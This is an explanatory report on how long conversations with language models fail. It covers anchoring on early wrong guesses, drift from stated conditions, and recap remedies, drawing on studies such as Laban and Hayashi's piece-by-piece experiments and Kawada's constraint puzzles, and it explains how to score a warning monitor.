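# How long conversations with language models fail, and how the failure can be detected

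## How a long conversation works and what counts as its failure

A large language model is a program that takes some text and produces the words likely to come next, a fragment at a time. People exchange messages with such models through chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to draft documents, plan projects or find faults in software. Agents run the same kind of model in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work through a task in many steps. Long exchanges can go wrong in ways that a single question and answer cannot. The model may settle on a wrong assumption, lose track of an earlier agreement or build on faulty earlier work, and past some point the user would do better to start a new conversation than to continue. Researchers have tried to measure how these failures happen, detect them during the conversation and find out what helps afterwards.

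A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply to it. A *run* is one complete conversation or agent task, including any tool calls, which are the model's requests to outside programs.

### What the model reads at each turn

A chat model keeps nothing in its head between turns. Training fixes its internal parameters, and a conversation leaves them as they were. When the user sends a tenth message, the chat software therefore passes the model everything that came before it: the developer's standing instructions, the nine earlier messages, the nine replies and any tool results. This text is the *history*, and the model reads it again at every turn. (Providers store some intermediate calculations to save time and money, but the model still works from the same text.)

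At each turn, the model reads its own earlier replies as well as the user's messages. The replies tend to be longer than the messages that prompt them. Suppose each user message is 100 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and each reply is 400. At the fortieth turn, the model reads 19,600 tokens of conversation, of which 15,600 are its own earlier output. By then it has read any mistake in its third reply 37 times.

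The *context window* limits how many tokens a model can handle at once, including the reply it is writing. Many current models can handle hundreds of thousands. When a history outgrows the window, the software has to cut the oldest turns or replace them with a summary, and the sentence in which the user stated a requirement may be lost. But models fail well before that happens. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 model configurations between May and July 2026 on 209 Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns, giving them the complete history each time. The best, GPT-5.5, met every requirement in only 41.1% of its final replies.

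In a side experiment with 17 of the configurations, Ye and colleagues tested whether a model's earlier replies help or hinder it. In one version, each model worked from a history containing its own replies. In a second, the user's messages stayed the same but the replies were blank or missing, and in a third, GPT-5.5 had written the whole history. The score was the share of requirements met, weighted by importance.

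In one type of task, the user repeatedly revises the same values and then asks for the final list. For example, a monthly price goes from 99 to 79, up to 129 and back to 99 before the user asks for the final price list. The average score on these tasks rose from 61.3% to 75.1% when the models' own replies were removed. The models already had all the information they needed, because the user's messages contained every update, but their own summaries had kept old values in the conversation. The effect varied widely between models. Kimi K2.5 in its reasoning mode went from 43.0% to 74.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at about 87%.

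Removing the model's replies did not help on another type of task, where the average was 44.3% with them and 41.2% without. In one example, a user mentions cat hair on the couch in the second turn, talks about other things for forty turns, and then asks for flowers for the living room, suggesting lilies, which are poisonous to cats. A history written by GPT-5.5 raised the average on such tasks to 53.4%. Ye and colleagues think that a good early reply states the aside about cat hair as an explicit condition that the model can use later. They ran each task only once per setting and used a single judge model, so the three-point difference may well be chance. The gap on the price-list tasks is too large to dismiss as chance. A model's own replies can therefore serve as useful notes or as a source of stale facts, and deleting them all would remove the useful notes along with the stale facts.

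### Bad turns, failed runs and unrecoverable runs

A bad turn is a reply that contains an error, while a failed run is one whose outcome does not do what the user needed. Many successful runs contain bad turns, and some experiments allow for this in their scoring. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) simulated users who reveal a task piece by piece, and found that models did markedly worse than when they got the whole task at once. They counted a conversation as solved as soon as the model gave one correct answer, even if it had already given three wrong ones.

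What counts as failure depends partly on what the user can tolerate. The GPT-5.5 replies were fully correct 41.1% of the time, but on average they met 77.2% of the weighted requirements. Many of the imperfect replies would be good enough for someone who can fix small mistakes by hand, but not for someone who forwards the text unread.

Whether to abandon a run depends on *C*, the probability that the run succeeds if the user continues it, and *R*, the probability that a new run succeeds if it starts with the same information from the user. The run is *unrecoverable* when *C* is smaller than *R*.

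Comparing a conversation with a restart is fair only if both contain the same information. People who start again often write a better first message because the failed attempt taught them what to mention, and we learn little about the old conversation when a restart does better for this reason. To control for this, Laban and Hayashi cut each task into pieces and gave the model one per turn, and in a separate condition gave it the same pieces as a list in a single message. If a model succeeds with the list but fails when the pieces arrive one at a time, neither missing facts nor altered wording can be the reason. Laban and Hayashi compared whole conversations, but the same idea can be applied partway through one. To test a conversation that has reached its twelfth turn, an experimenter would continue it many times from that point and compare the results with many new runs that start with only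 the user's information.

In an invented example, a user and a model have spent twelve turns on a budget. The model got a date wrong in turn 4 and added up a column wrongly in turn 7. Of 100 copies continued from this point, 80 end in a correct budget, compared with 70 of 100 new runs. The run is recoverable despite its two errors, since the history also holds ten turns of sound work that a restart would have to redo. In another run, the model wrongly assumed at turn 3 that all prices included tax, and every later formula relies on that assumption. Only 30 of 100 continued copies now succeed, compared with the same 70 new runs. This run has only one original error but counts as unrecoverable, even though some of its continued copies still succeed.

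A run can also be certain to fail without being unrecoverable in this sense, if the task is beyond the model and a restart would fail too. This is common. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, runs each of its test tasks six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for an agent built on GPT-5, a model from August 2025. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Restarting under the same conditions would probably not have helped with the tasks it always failed.

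### Length alone does not doom a run

METR's main measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an agent has an even chance of completing. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, fits a curve relating an agent's success to the time the humans needed, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reported that public models were quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that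 would take people far longer than the original ones, and some abilities were still growing exponentially. On METR's original plot, the length of task that leading models could complete had doubled every four months.

A time horizon describes how hard a task is. The agent usually finishes several times faster than a person, partly because it takes fewer steps. The figure is still relevant to long histories because METR does not count many small jobs as one long task. It treats a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Agents that complete such tasks must be using a long record of their own actions without failing because of it.

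This evidence applies only partly to ordinary conversation. At the horizon an agent fails as often as it succeeds, and METR's standard tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions at the start and no user who adds a forgotten requirement halfway through. Models also do worse where nobody can check the result automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Still, a rule that stopped every run after a fixed number of turns would discard a lot of good work, so a useful warning has to depend on something other than length.

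### How to score a warning system

A *monitor* is a program or model that scores a run while it is in progress and can raise an alarm. To test one, researchers can let every run finish and record where the monitor would have stopped it. If they stopped the runs, they could not know which of them would have succeeded. The table gives invented results for 100 runs.

| | Monitor stops the run | Monitor lets it finish | Total |
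|---|---|---|---|
| Would have succeeded | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Would have failed | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

The six runs in the upper left are *false alarms*, meaning that the monitor stopped them but they would have succeeded. *Success retention* is the share of runs that would have succeeded that the monitor lets finish, here 54 of 60, or 90%. *Failure capture* is the share of runs that would have failed that it stops, here 28 of 40, or 70%. Judging a monitor requires both numbers, because one that never raises an alarm retains every success but captures no failures, and one that stops every run does the reverse.

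Both figures depend on how high a risk score must be before the monitor raises an alarm. *AUC* (short for "area under the curve") does not depend on that threshold. It is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failing run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful run. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

The 100 runs make 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs of one failure and one success. If the monitor stops every run whose score passes a threshold, each of the 28 stopped failures must have scored higher than each of the 54 successes it let through, which puts 1,512 pairs in the right order. The 6 false alarms must likewise have scored higher than the 12 missed failures, which puts 72 pairs in the wrong order. The table doesn't show the order of the other 816, so the AUC could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.97. Finding the exact value requires the individual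 scores, and two monitors with the same AUC can still differ a good deal at the threshold in use.

None of the four measures accounts for restarting. Some of the 28 captured failures in the table may be on tasks that would fail again after a restart, and stopping those saves time and money but doesn't produce a success. How many false alarms a user should tolerate depends on what happens after the alarm.

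### The kinds of failure, and how common they are

Four kinds of failure recur in the research. *Anchoring* is a model's tendency to keep to its earlier answer when new information contradicts it. *Drift* is a gradual departure from instructions, established facts or the model's usual character, often without any open contradiction. In *repeated patching*, the model repeatedly tries to fix the same fault, building each attempt on the last failed one. It may cause a *regression* by breaking something that worked before. An *unsupported claim* is a statement presented as fact that neither the cited source nor the conversation supports, and later turns may build on it.

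It is hard to establish how often such things happen in real use because companies seldom publish their logs. Ye and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese company Tencent, offer one of the few counts. Human reviewers first sorted the failures in conversations with a large Chinese chatbot, which the team describes as "returned" conversations, into six mechanisms. To see how much these mechanisms covered, the team took a separate random sample of 2,000 conversations with at least four user messages each. After removing duplicates and damaged records, they labelled 1,875 conversations with help from a language model. For each conversation, the labeller picked out the most serious failure, decided whether it belonged to one of the six mechanisms, and described it freely if it did not.

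Of the 1,875 conversations, 1,354 (72.2%) contained a substantive problem. In 643 of those (47.5%), the worst problem was a failure of multi-turn state control, meaning that the model lost track of what currently applied in the conversation or acted against it. Most often, the model was imprecise in carrying out requirements that had accumulated and changed over many turns. The second most common mechanism was misreading what a word such as "it" referred to, and the third was acting before the agreed conditions were met. For example, a user specifies which formal notices justify quarantining a batch of medicine, and the model later draws up the quarantine table although no notice has arrived. Less often, the model forgot early constraints, used outdated values or confused similar objects.

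The other 711 problem cases, slightly more than half, mostly involved failures that can also occur in a single exchange: unsupported claims, faults in tools or text generation, missing or truncated answers, gaps in specialist knowledge, and wrong refusals or other safety problems.

The 72.2% can't be generalized to all chatbot conversations, because the sample came from a pool that a coarse filter had narrowed to likely problem cases. The split between the two groups is more informative, but it also relies on one label per conversation. If a model invented a fact in turn 5 and lost track of a requirement in turn 20, only the more serious failure was counted. Anchoring and repeated patching are not separate categories among the six mechanisms, so the audit cannot measure how common they are. The evidence on both comes mainly from experiments.

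## Early wrong guesses that the model does not give up

People often open a conversation with part of a request and add details as they think of them. The model can ask for what is missing, or it can guess and answer at once. A wrong guess does little harm if the model drops it when the real detail arrives, but the model often keeps it and bases later replies on it. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 experiment by Laban and Hayashi, in which simulated users revealed a task piece by piece.

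### From one instruction to several turns

Laban and Hayashi took their instructions from existing tests, each with its own way of scoring answers. A language model split every instruction into separate facts and reworded them as messages a user might type, and two of the researchers reviewed the results by hand. The first message always gives the overall goal, and the others make sense in any order. In one school math problem, for example, Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to find how long he needs to have 60. The first of its five messages asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The other four add, one at a time, that the fight is with his sister, how many snowballs he makes an hour, how many he wants and how fast they melt.

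On most tasks, GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024, played the user. It saw all the pieces and the conversation so far, and each turn it reworded and revealed at most one piece, choosing the one that fitted best. This let it answer if the model under test asked, for example, whether any snowballs melt. A program checked every full answer the model under test attempted, and the conversation ended when an answer was correct or the user had no pieces left. Nobody told the model under test that more information was coming.

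The main experiment also had a third condition, in which the model got the original instruction whole instead of one piece per turn or all the pieces as a list in one message. Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models in each condition, from small open ones to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the strongest in early 2025. The 600 instructions covered six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling outside programs, solving school math problems, captioning tables, and summarizing about twenty documents with citations. Each model ran each instruction ten times in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

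An invented conversation built from the snowball pieces shows how a run can fail. Jay needs 60 snowballs, makes 20 an hour and loses 8 an hour to melting, so the right answer is five hours. Suppose the model answers the opening question by guessing that Jay needs 30 snowballs and makes one a minute, which takes half an hour. The piece about the sister changes nothing. When the user says that Jay makes 20 an hour, the model corrects its answer to an hour and a half, still using its target of 30. The fourth piece sets the target at 60, and the model answers three hours, which is right given what the user has said so far. Then the user mentions the melting. The model keeps its three hours, calculates that 24 snowballs melt in that time, and adds 1.2 hours to replace them. Its answer of 4.2 hours leaves out the snowballs that melt during the extra 1.2 hours. The user has no more pieces, so the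 run has failed. The model replaced its invented target when the user gave the real one, but it kept building on a calculation it had set up before the user mentioned the melting.

### A lower average and much wider swings

Each run received a score from 0 to 100, and Laban and Hayashi computed three figures from the ten runs of each instruction. The *average* is the mean score. *Aptitude* is the 90th percentile, roughly what the model achieves in its best runs. *Unreliability* is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the gap between a very good run and a very bad one.

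Suppose ten runs with the whole instruction score 80, 80, 85, 90, 90, 90, 90, 95, 100 and 100. Their average is 90, the aptitude 100 and the unreliability 20. Ten runs with one piece per turn score 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 90. Their average is 55, the aptitude 90 and the unreliability 70. The average has dropped by 39%, although the best runs are nearly as good as before.

Across the 15 models and six tasks, the average score was 39% lower when the models received the instruction one piece per turn than when they received the original instruction. GPT-4.1's score fell from 91.7 to 70.7 on math and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. The models kept 95.1% of their original score when all the pieces came in one message, so the rewording explains very little of the loss. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. For a typical instruction, a good run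 and a bad run of the same model ended about 50 points apart.

The 16% fall in aptitude is less reassuring than it sounds. On four of the six tasks, each run scores either 0 or 100, so two successes in ten runs give an aptitude of 100 even though the average is only 20. A small fall in aptitude therefore means that a few of the ten runs still succeeded on most instructions, which mainly helps a user who is willing to try again.

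Lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word, does not remove the swings when the instruction comes one piece per turn. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o's unreliability fell to 2.8 points with the whole instruction in one message, but with one piece per turn it stayed at about 30 points for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, even when the simulated user also ran at zero. Models are not perfectly repeatable at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

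On code and math, conversations in which the model first attempted a full answer within the first fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, against 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. (On the other four tasks, the models nearly always answered at once, so no comparison was possible.) This is only a correlation, and the problems that invite an early answer may differ from the rest. The correct programs that models reached over several turns were also 27% longer on average than the correct programs they wrote from the whole instruction. Laban and Hayashi think models leave old assumptions in place and add to them when new requirements arrive.

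Newer models do better on the same tasks, but they still score lower when the instruction is split across turns. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison with five models and scored only the final reply. On a scale from 0 to 1, giving the instruction one piece per turn instead of whole lowered the score by 0.193 for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and by 0.137 for the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna. Grok 4.5 scored highest with whole instructions but dropped by 0.164, more than Luna.

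### When users change their minds

The simulated users in these experiments only add information, while real users also correct themselves and move on to other tasks. In July 2026, *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville) tested three kinds of change. In a *reveal*, the user adds a detail, such as being vegan, to a request for a restaurant in New York. In a *revision*, the user replaces a detail and asks for Brooklyn instead. In a *switch*, the user moves to a related task, such as booking a table, and some of the earlier details still apply.

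Tack and colleagues built each conversation backwards from an existing test question. By the last turn, the user's request matches the original question exactly, so the original checker can grade the final answer. For the earlier turns, a language model wrote wrong details for the user to correct later and related tasks for the user to ask about first. Each conversation contained two reveals, two revisions and two switches over at most seven turns. The table gives the percentage accuracy of six of the nine models on the original questions and at the end of the changing conversations.

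| Model | GSM8K (school math) | BIRD-SQL (database queries) | BrowseComp+ (research by search) | SWE-bench Verified (software repair) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80.0 → 71.0 | 65.0 → 57.0 | 86.0 → 80.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75.0 → 72.0 | 51.0 → 40.0 | 86.0 → 84.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75.0 → 68.0 | 55.0 → 52.0 | 86.0 → 72.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76.0 → 53.0 | 36.0 → 15.0 | 76.0 → 76.0 |
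| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72.0 → 66.0 | 49.0 → 34.0 | 72.0 → 0.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75.0 → 67.0 | 50.0 → 33.0 | 84.0 → 0.0 |

All nine models lost between 16% and 23% of their accuracy on school math, which they solve almost perfectly when they get the whole problem at once. On software repair, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 lost almost no accuracy, GPT-5.5 lost six points (three tasks out of 50), and three models, including Mistral Large 3, scored zero.

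Those zeros are weak evidence of how well the models understood the user. The agents could make 100 tool calls per turn, and Tack and colleagues report that several, including GPT-5.1, reached this limit and timed out. Most of the calls searched or read files, and fewer than 4 in 100 ran or changed any code. GPT-5.1 still repaired 50% of the programs when the user only revealed details and 62% when the user only revised them, but it repaired none once the conversation included switches. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 were allowed 200 calls per turn because they hit the limit more readily, so DeepSeek V3.2's unchanged score comes from a slightly different test. An agent repairing software can also reread the code at every turn, so it depends less on its memory of the conversation than a model solving a word problem does. This may be why the strongest models continued to perform so well.

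On school math, switches were the hardest of the three kinds of change for GPT-5.5. It scored 87.5% after two switches, compared with 96% after two reveals, 97% after two revisions and 99% on the original problems. On these problems at least, a current model usually replaces a detail when the user says openly that it was wrong. In the snowball conversation, the mistaken method is the model's own, and the user never mentions it.

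Switches are hard in a different way, because the model has to work out which old details still apply. Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 at the end of each turn to state what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time after two reveals and 96% after two revisions, but only 82% after two switches. Some of the lost accuracy on math must therefore come from answering the wrong question. This order of difficulty does not hold on every test. On BrowseComp+, two reveals alone lowered GPT-5.5's score from 65% to 46%, a larger drop than all six changes together caused. With 100 questions per test, chance could account for part of that.

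### Whether the model's own replies do the harm

If a model fails because it sticks to its earlier replies, it should do better when those replies are removed. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested this on 48 math problems from the piece-by-piece collection, with the analysis fixed in advance. Three older models each answered every problem twice with the same user messages, once with their own earlier replies in the history and once without them.

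GPT-4o-mini solved 43 of the 48 problems with its earlier replies removed from the history and 33 with them left in. Mistral-7B solved 17 without its replies and 3 with them. Llama-4 Scout went from 46 to 41, a difference that could be due to chance. Across the three models, 34 problems were solved only without the replies and 5 only with them. Replies can also do harm without anchoring the model on a wrong guess. Mistral-7B often asked for more information in its early turns, as it should, and then tended to keep asking after the user had supplied everything. Şenol warns that removing the replies also shortens the history and moves the user's messages closer together, so the content of the replies may not account for the whole difference.

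Li and colleagues replayed the user's messages from finished conversations, replacing every earlier model reply with the word "Acknowledged". To test whether a shorter history explained any improvement, they also ran a version on 264 conversations that repeated the word until it filled as much space as the original reply. The score rose by 0.069 with the short filler and by 0.068 with the long one, so the improvement came from removing what the model had written, not from shortening the history.

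Over all 2,973 conversations, however, the gain was just 0.027, from 0.550 to 0.577. This recovers only about a seventh of the average loss of about 0.19 from giving instructions one piece per turn instead of all at once. Large effects in both directions partly cancel out in this average. On the tasks with a right or wrong answer, blanking the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores rose by 0.223 on calls to outside programs and fell by 0.133 on Python functions, probably because a model that is extending a program needs to see it. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall without its replies. The average effect on math was small over these five models, although Şenol's older models had gained a lot there. Some of the rescued runs would also have succeeded on a second try with nothing changed. Li and colleagues checked for that on 40 selected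 conversations of one small model, Qwen3-14B, and found that blanking the replies still scored 0.358 higher than generating the last reply again.

This agrees with the experiment by Ye and colleagues described earlier, in which deleting a model's replies removed both stale prices and useful notes from the conversation. The wrong guess usually appears in only some of the replies, and researchers can partly locate it afterwards by blanking one reply at a time.

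In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes in conversations on purpose. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number. At every turn, the user named a word and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the earlier replies so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong. They counted a new reply as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong.

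The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made at turn 100. Larger models coped better with the length of the history. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but planted errors still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another.

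The effect disappeared in the versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier total was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. This seems to contradict Laban and Hayashi, who found that two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. A difference between the tasks may explain this. In the running total, the rule is the same at every turn, and an old slip contains no information about what the user wants. In the piece-by-piece tasks, an old reply may contain an invented requirement, and the model has to remember that the user did not ask for it. Longer reasoning at each turn can prevent the model from copying a slip without establishing whether a requirement came from the user. Laban and Hayashi also found that the reasoning models' replies were 33% longer,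 which leaves more room for assumptions. The 2026 models that Tack and colleagues tested at default reasoning settings still lost accuracy when the user's wishes changed.

### Repeating what the user said

If the user's facts are scattered among the model's guesses, one remedy is to state them again. Laban and Hayashi tested this in two ways with two OpenAI models from 2024, on the four tasks with right or wrong answers. In the first, the user gave all the pieces, then repeated them together in an extra last message. In the second, the user repeated all the earlier pieces at every turn. The table gives the average scores.

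| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then all repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn, earlier ones repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The recap at the end recovered about half of what the models had lost, and the repetition at every turn recovered less. The recap contains the same facts as the list in the second row of the table, so the remaining gap of 14 to 18 points must come from the conversation before the recap.

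GPT-4o solved 59.1% of the runs before any recap and 76.6% after it, so the recap rescued about 43% of the failed runs (17.5 of 40.9 percentage points). A new conversation with the full list solved 90.9% of all runs. Even if it solved every task that the long conversations had solved, it must also have solved at least 78% of those that they had failed. For GPT-4o-mini, the two figures are 32% and at least 69%. This rough comparison assumes that the conversations with a recap went like the others until the last message. If so, once these models had seen every piece and still had no right answer, a new conversation with the full list was on average much more likely to succeed than a recap in the old one.

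Recaps help newer models too. At every turn, Tack and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a correct recap of what the user now wanted and which details applied. On database queries with task switches, this raised its accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% on the original questions. The recaps came from the script behind the conversation, which an ordinary chat product doesn't have. Just telling the model to list the relevant details before it answered also helped.

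Laban and Hayashi advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to summarize everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with the summary. This saves typing, but users should read the summary first. If the model has mixed its own guesses with the user's facts, it can include those guesses in the summary, and in the new conversation they would look like the user's own words.

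### Simulated users and real ones

These results may not hold outside the laboratory, because the simulated users behave oddly. They divide a request as finely as possible, never say that an answer looks wrong, and never change the subject. The users in the tests by Tack and colleagues mostly follow a script regardless of what the model says, so a good clarifying question gets no reply. Laban and Hayashi themselves cite an experiment in which people who had to convey a complete instruction by chat gave all of it at once about a third of the time.

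Huang, Choshen and colleagues raise this objection and offer the best evidence on it in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026). They repeated the piece-by-piece math problems and found that removing the models' replies recovered part of the lost accuracy. Then they took 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 turns from two public collections, had GPT-5.2 and three smaller models write new replies to the users' messages, and asked GPT-5 to judge which replies were better.

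Removing the model's earlier replies from these real conversations lowered quality modestly, most clearly for GPT-5.2 and the small Qwen3-4B. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary kept quality about as good as with the full text, or improved it, for three of the four models. One reason removing the replies did not help more is that about 36% of the later messages were new requests that made sense alone, such as a question about Python after one on another topic. An early wrong guess is unlikely to affect the answers to such requests. Similarly, when Laban and Hayashi split a translation task over several turns, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini did worse, because each new pair of sentences could be translated without revising the rest.

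Carried-over mistakes still turned up in the real chats. One user asked for code to plot data points with a method called UMAP, and three turns later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model introduced a bug by copying a setting from the UMAP code into the new program, but wrote correct code when its earlier reply was not in the context. Huang and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to look for such cases in replies by GPT-5.2, and it flagged 104 of 729 turns (14.3%), in 59 of 150 conversations. The most common kind was a reply that followed the content or style of an earlier answer instead of the user's latest message.

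One check replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length in the three most common kinds of case, and all 96 marked problems disappeared. A model cannot carry over a mistake from a reply that is no longer there, so much of this result was inevitable and the evidence is weaker than it looks. The check does rule out length alone as the cause of the problems.

Laban and Hayashi believe that their simulation instead understates the problem, because their simulated users always cooperate, never contradict themselves and eventually supply everything the task requires. In a sample they read by hand, about 98% of the conversations were valid despite occasional mistakes by the simulated user. They also tested whether splitting the instructions into many pieces caused the problem, by dividing 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable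 with only two pieces.

The 39% is best read as the loss on one kind of conversation, in which every new message changes the whole answer and nobody points out a mistake. Work on budgets, contracts and programs often develops this way, but a series of separate questions does not. Real users can also point out mistakes, which the simulated users never did. The strongest 2026 models usually accept an explicit correction, so a user who notices a false assumption and names it has a fair chance of getting rid of it. This is harder for a user who does not know the answer and has no reason to doubt the figure of 4.2 hours.

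## Drift from instructions, established facts and usual character

When a model drifts, it usually accepts a condition, works with it for a while and later answers as if nobody had mentioned it. This looks like the opposite of holding on to an early wrong guess, where the model keeps too much of what came before. Drift from facts, instructions and character each needs its own measure, and whether drift seems to get steadily worse depends partly on the measure used.

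### Dropped conditions and contradictions

Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, tested models on puzzles whose answers can all be checked by a program. A simulated user asks for a seating plan, a timetable or a matching of people to attributes, and adds one to three conditions per turn for four to ten turns. At each turn the model must give a complete plan that meets all the conditions so far. The 816 test puzzles come from a generator that adds a condition only if some plan can still satisfy all of them.

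One puzzle seats seven people at a round table with seats numbered 1 to 7. In the first turn, the user asks for Karen to be in seat 3 and not next to Ruby, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, complies. Over the next two turns, the user adds that Charlie must not sit next to Frank, Karen next to Noah, or Tina next to Frank. In the fourth turn, Diana must have seat 6, Frank must not sit next to Ruby, and Noah must not sit next to Charlie. The model's new plan puts Karen in seat 4, although every condition can be met with her in seat 3. One order that does so, from seat 1, is Tina, Charlie, Karen, Frank, Noah, Diana, Ruby.

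To tell this failure from a contradiction, Kawada's software keeps a *ledger*, a running list of the conditions it has extracted from the conversation. A *solver*, a program that works out whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, first checks the ledger alone. If the ledger contained both "Karen is in seat 3" and "Karen is in seat 4", no plan could satisfy it, and Kawada would count a contradiction. The solver then checks the ledger together with the model's answer. In the seating puzzle, the ledger passes alone but fails once the solver adds "Karen is in seat 4" from the answer. Kawada calls this *satisfiable drift*. A system that only checks its own records for inconsistencies would miss it.

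Kawada also tried to repair the errors. When a check failed, the model got up to two more attempts, with a message naming the type of fault. If the ledger was contradictory, the message also listed a minimal set of conditions that could not all be true. The table compares repair with the best of three methods that did not use it: answering directly, reasoning briefly first, and reading the ledger at every turn.

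| Model | Correct plans, best method without repair | Correct plans, with repair | Turn-10 accuracy as a share of turn-1 accuracy, with repair | Drift as a share of remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2% | 30.0% | 8.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.4% | 38.2% | 15.7% | 98.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 53.7% | 68.7% | 48.3% | 99.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 53.9% | 62.7% | 42.9% | 99.9% |

Repair helped every model, but accuracy still fell steeply in later turns. The share of correct plans fell from 93% at turn one to 40% at turn ten for the largest model, gpt-oss-120b, and from 72% to 6% for Qwen3-8B.

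The last column is not very surprising, because the user's conditions never conflict. The ledger can become contradictory only when the software records something wrongly, and this was rare from the start. Across all the Qwen3-8B runs with repair, the solver found one contradictory ledger and 12,089 answers that violated a consistent one. Users who change their minds would probably cause more contradictions. Kawada's "drift" includes forgetting, but also answers that violate a condition from the current turn. In the second turn of the seating puzzle, for instance, Qwen3-8B put Charlie next to Frank just after the user had asked it not to.

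The growing number of conditions also partly explains the fall with depth. The puzzles add about 1.7 conditions per turn, so a plan must meet about 17 of them by turn ten. A model that meets each condition 95% of the time, independently of the others, would meet two together 90% of the time and all 17 together 42% of the time. Those rates are close to the actual figures for gpt-oss-120b, so the decline does not show that the model grew more forgetful as the conversation went on. Unlike Laban and Hayashi, Kawada never gave the model all the conditions in one message, so we cannot tell how much of the loss comes from the conversation and how much from the harder puzzle.

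When an answer broke a condition in the ledger, a second attempt usually did not fix it. Qwen3-8B ended with a correct plan in 4.0% of such cases and gpt-oss-20b in 33.3%. The repair message did not identify the broken condition, although the solver could have found it. Kawada suggests adding the condition to the message, which seems the obvious next experiment.

### Whether drift levels off

A different measure gives a calmer picture. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, compared the model under test with a reference model, GPT-4.1, at every turn. Both read the same conversation, and GPT-4.1 also has the user's original goal. A language model gives every possible continuation a probability, and the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far two sets of probabilities lie apart:

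*D* = Σ *q*(*y*) log [*q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*)]

*q*(*y*) is the tested model's probability for continuation *y*, and *p*(*y*) is the reference model's. If the tested model assigns two continuations 80% and 20% while the reference model assigns them 50% each, *D* is 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4, or about 0.19. *D* is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities.

Dongre and colleagues describe the change from one turn to the next with a recurrence:

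*D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ + *g*(*D*ₜ) + *η*ₜ − *δ*ₜ

Here *g* is the systematic tendency to drift or recover at the current divergence, *η* is random variation, and *δ* is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. If *g* is positive at low divergence and negative at high divergence, *D* moves toward a level where the average change is zero. To estimate this level, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line, *a* + *bD*, to the observed changes. The line crosses zero at *D* = −*a*/*b*. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, they found *a* = 29.2 and *b* = −1.43, which gives a level of 20.4. The expected change is −6.6 at a divergence of 25 and +7.7 at 15.

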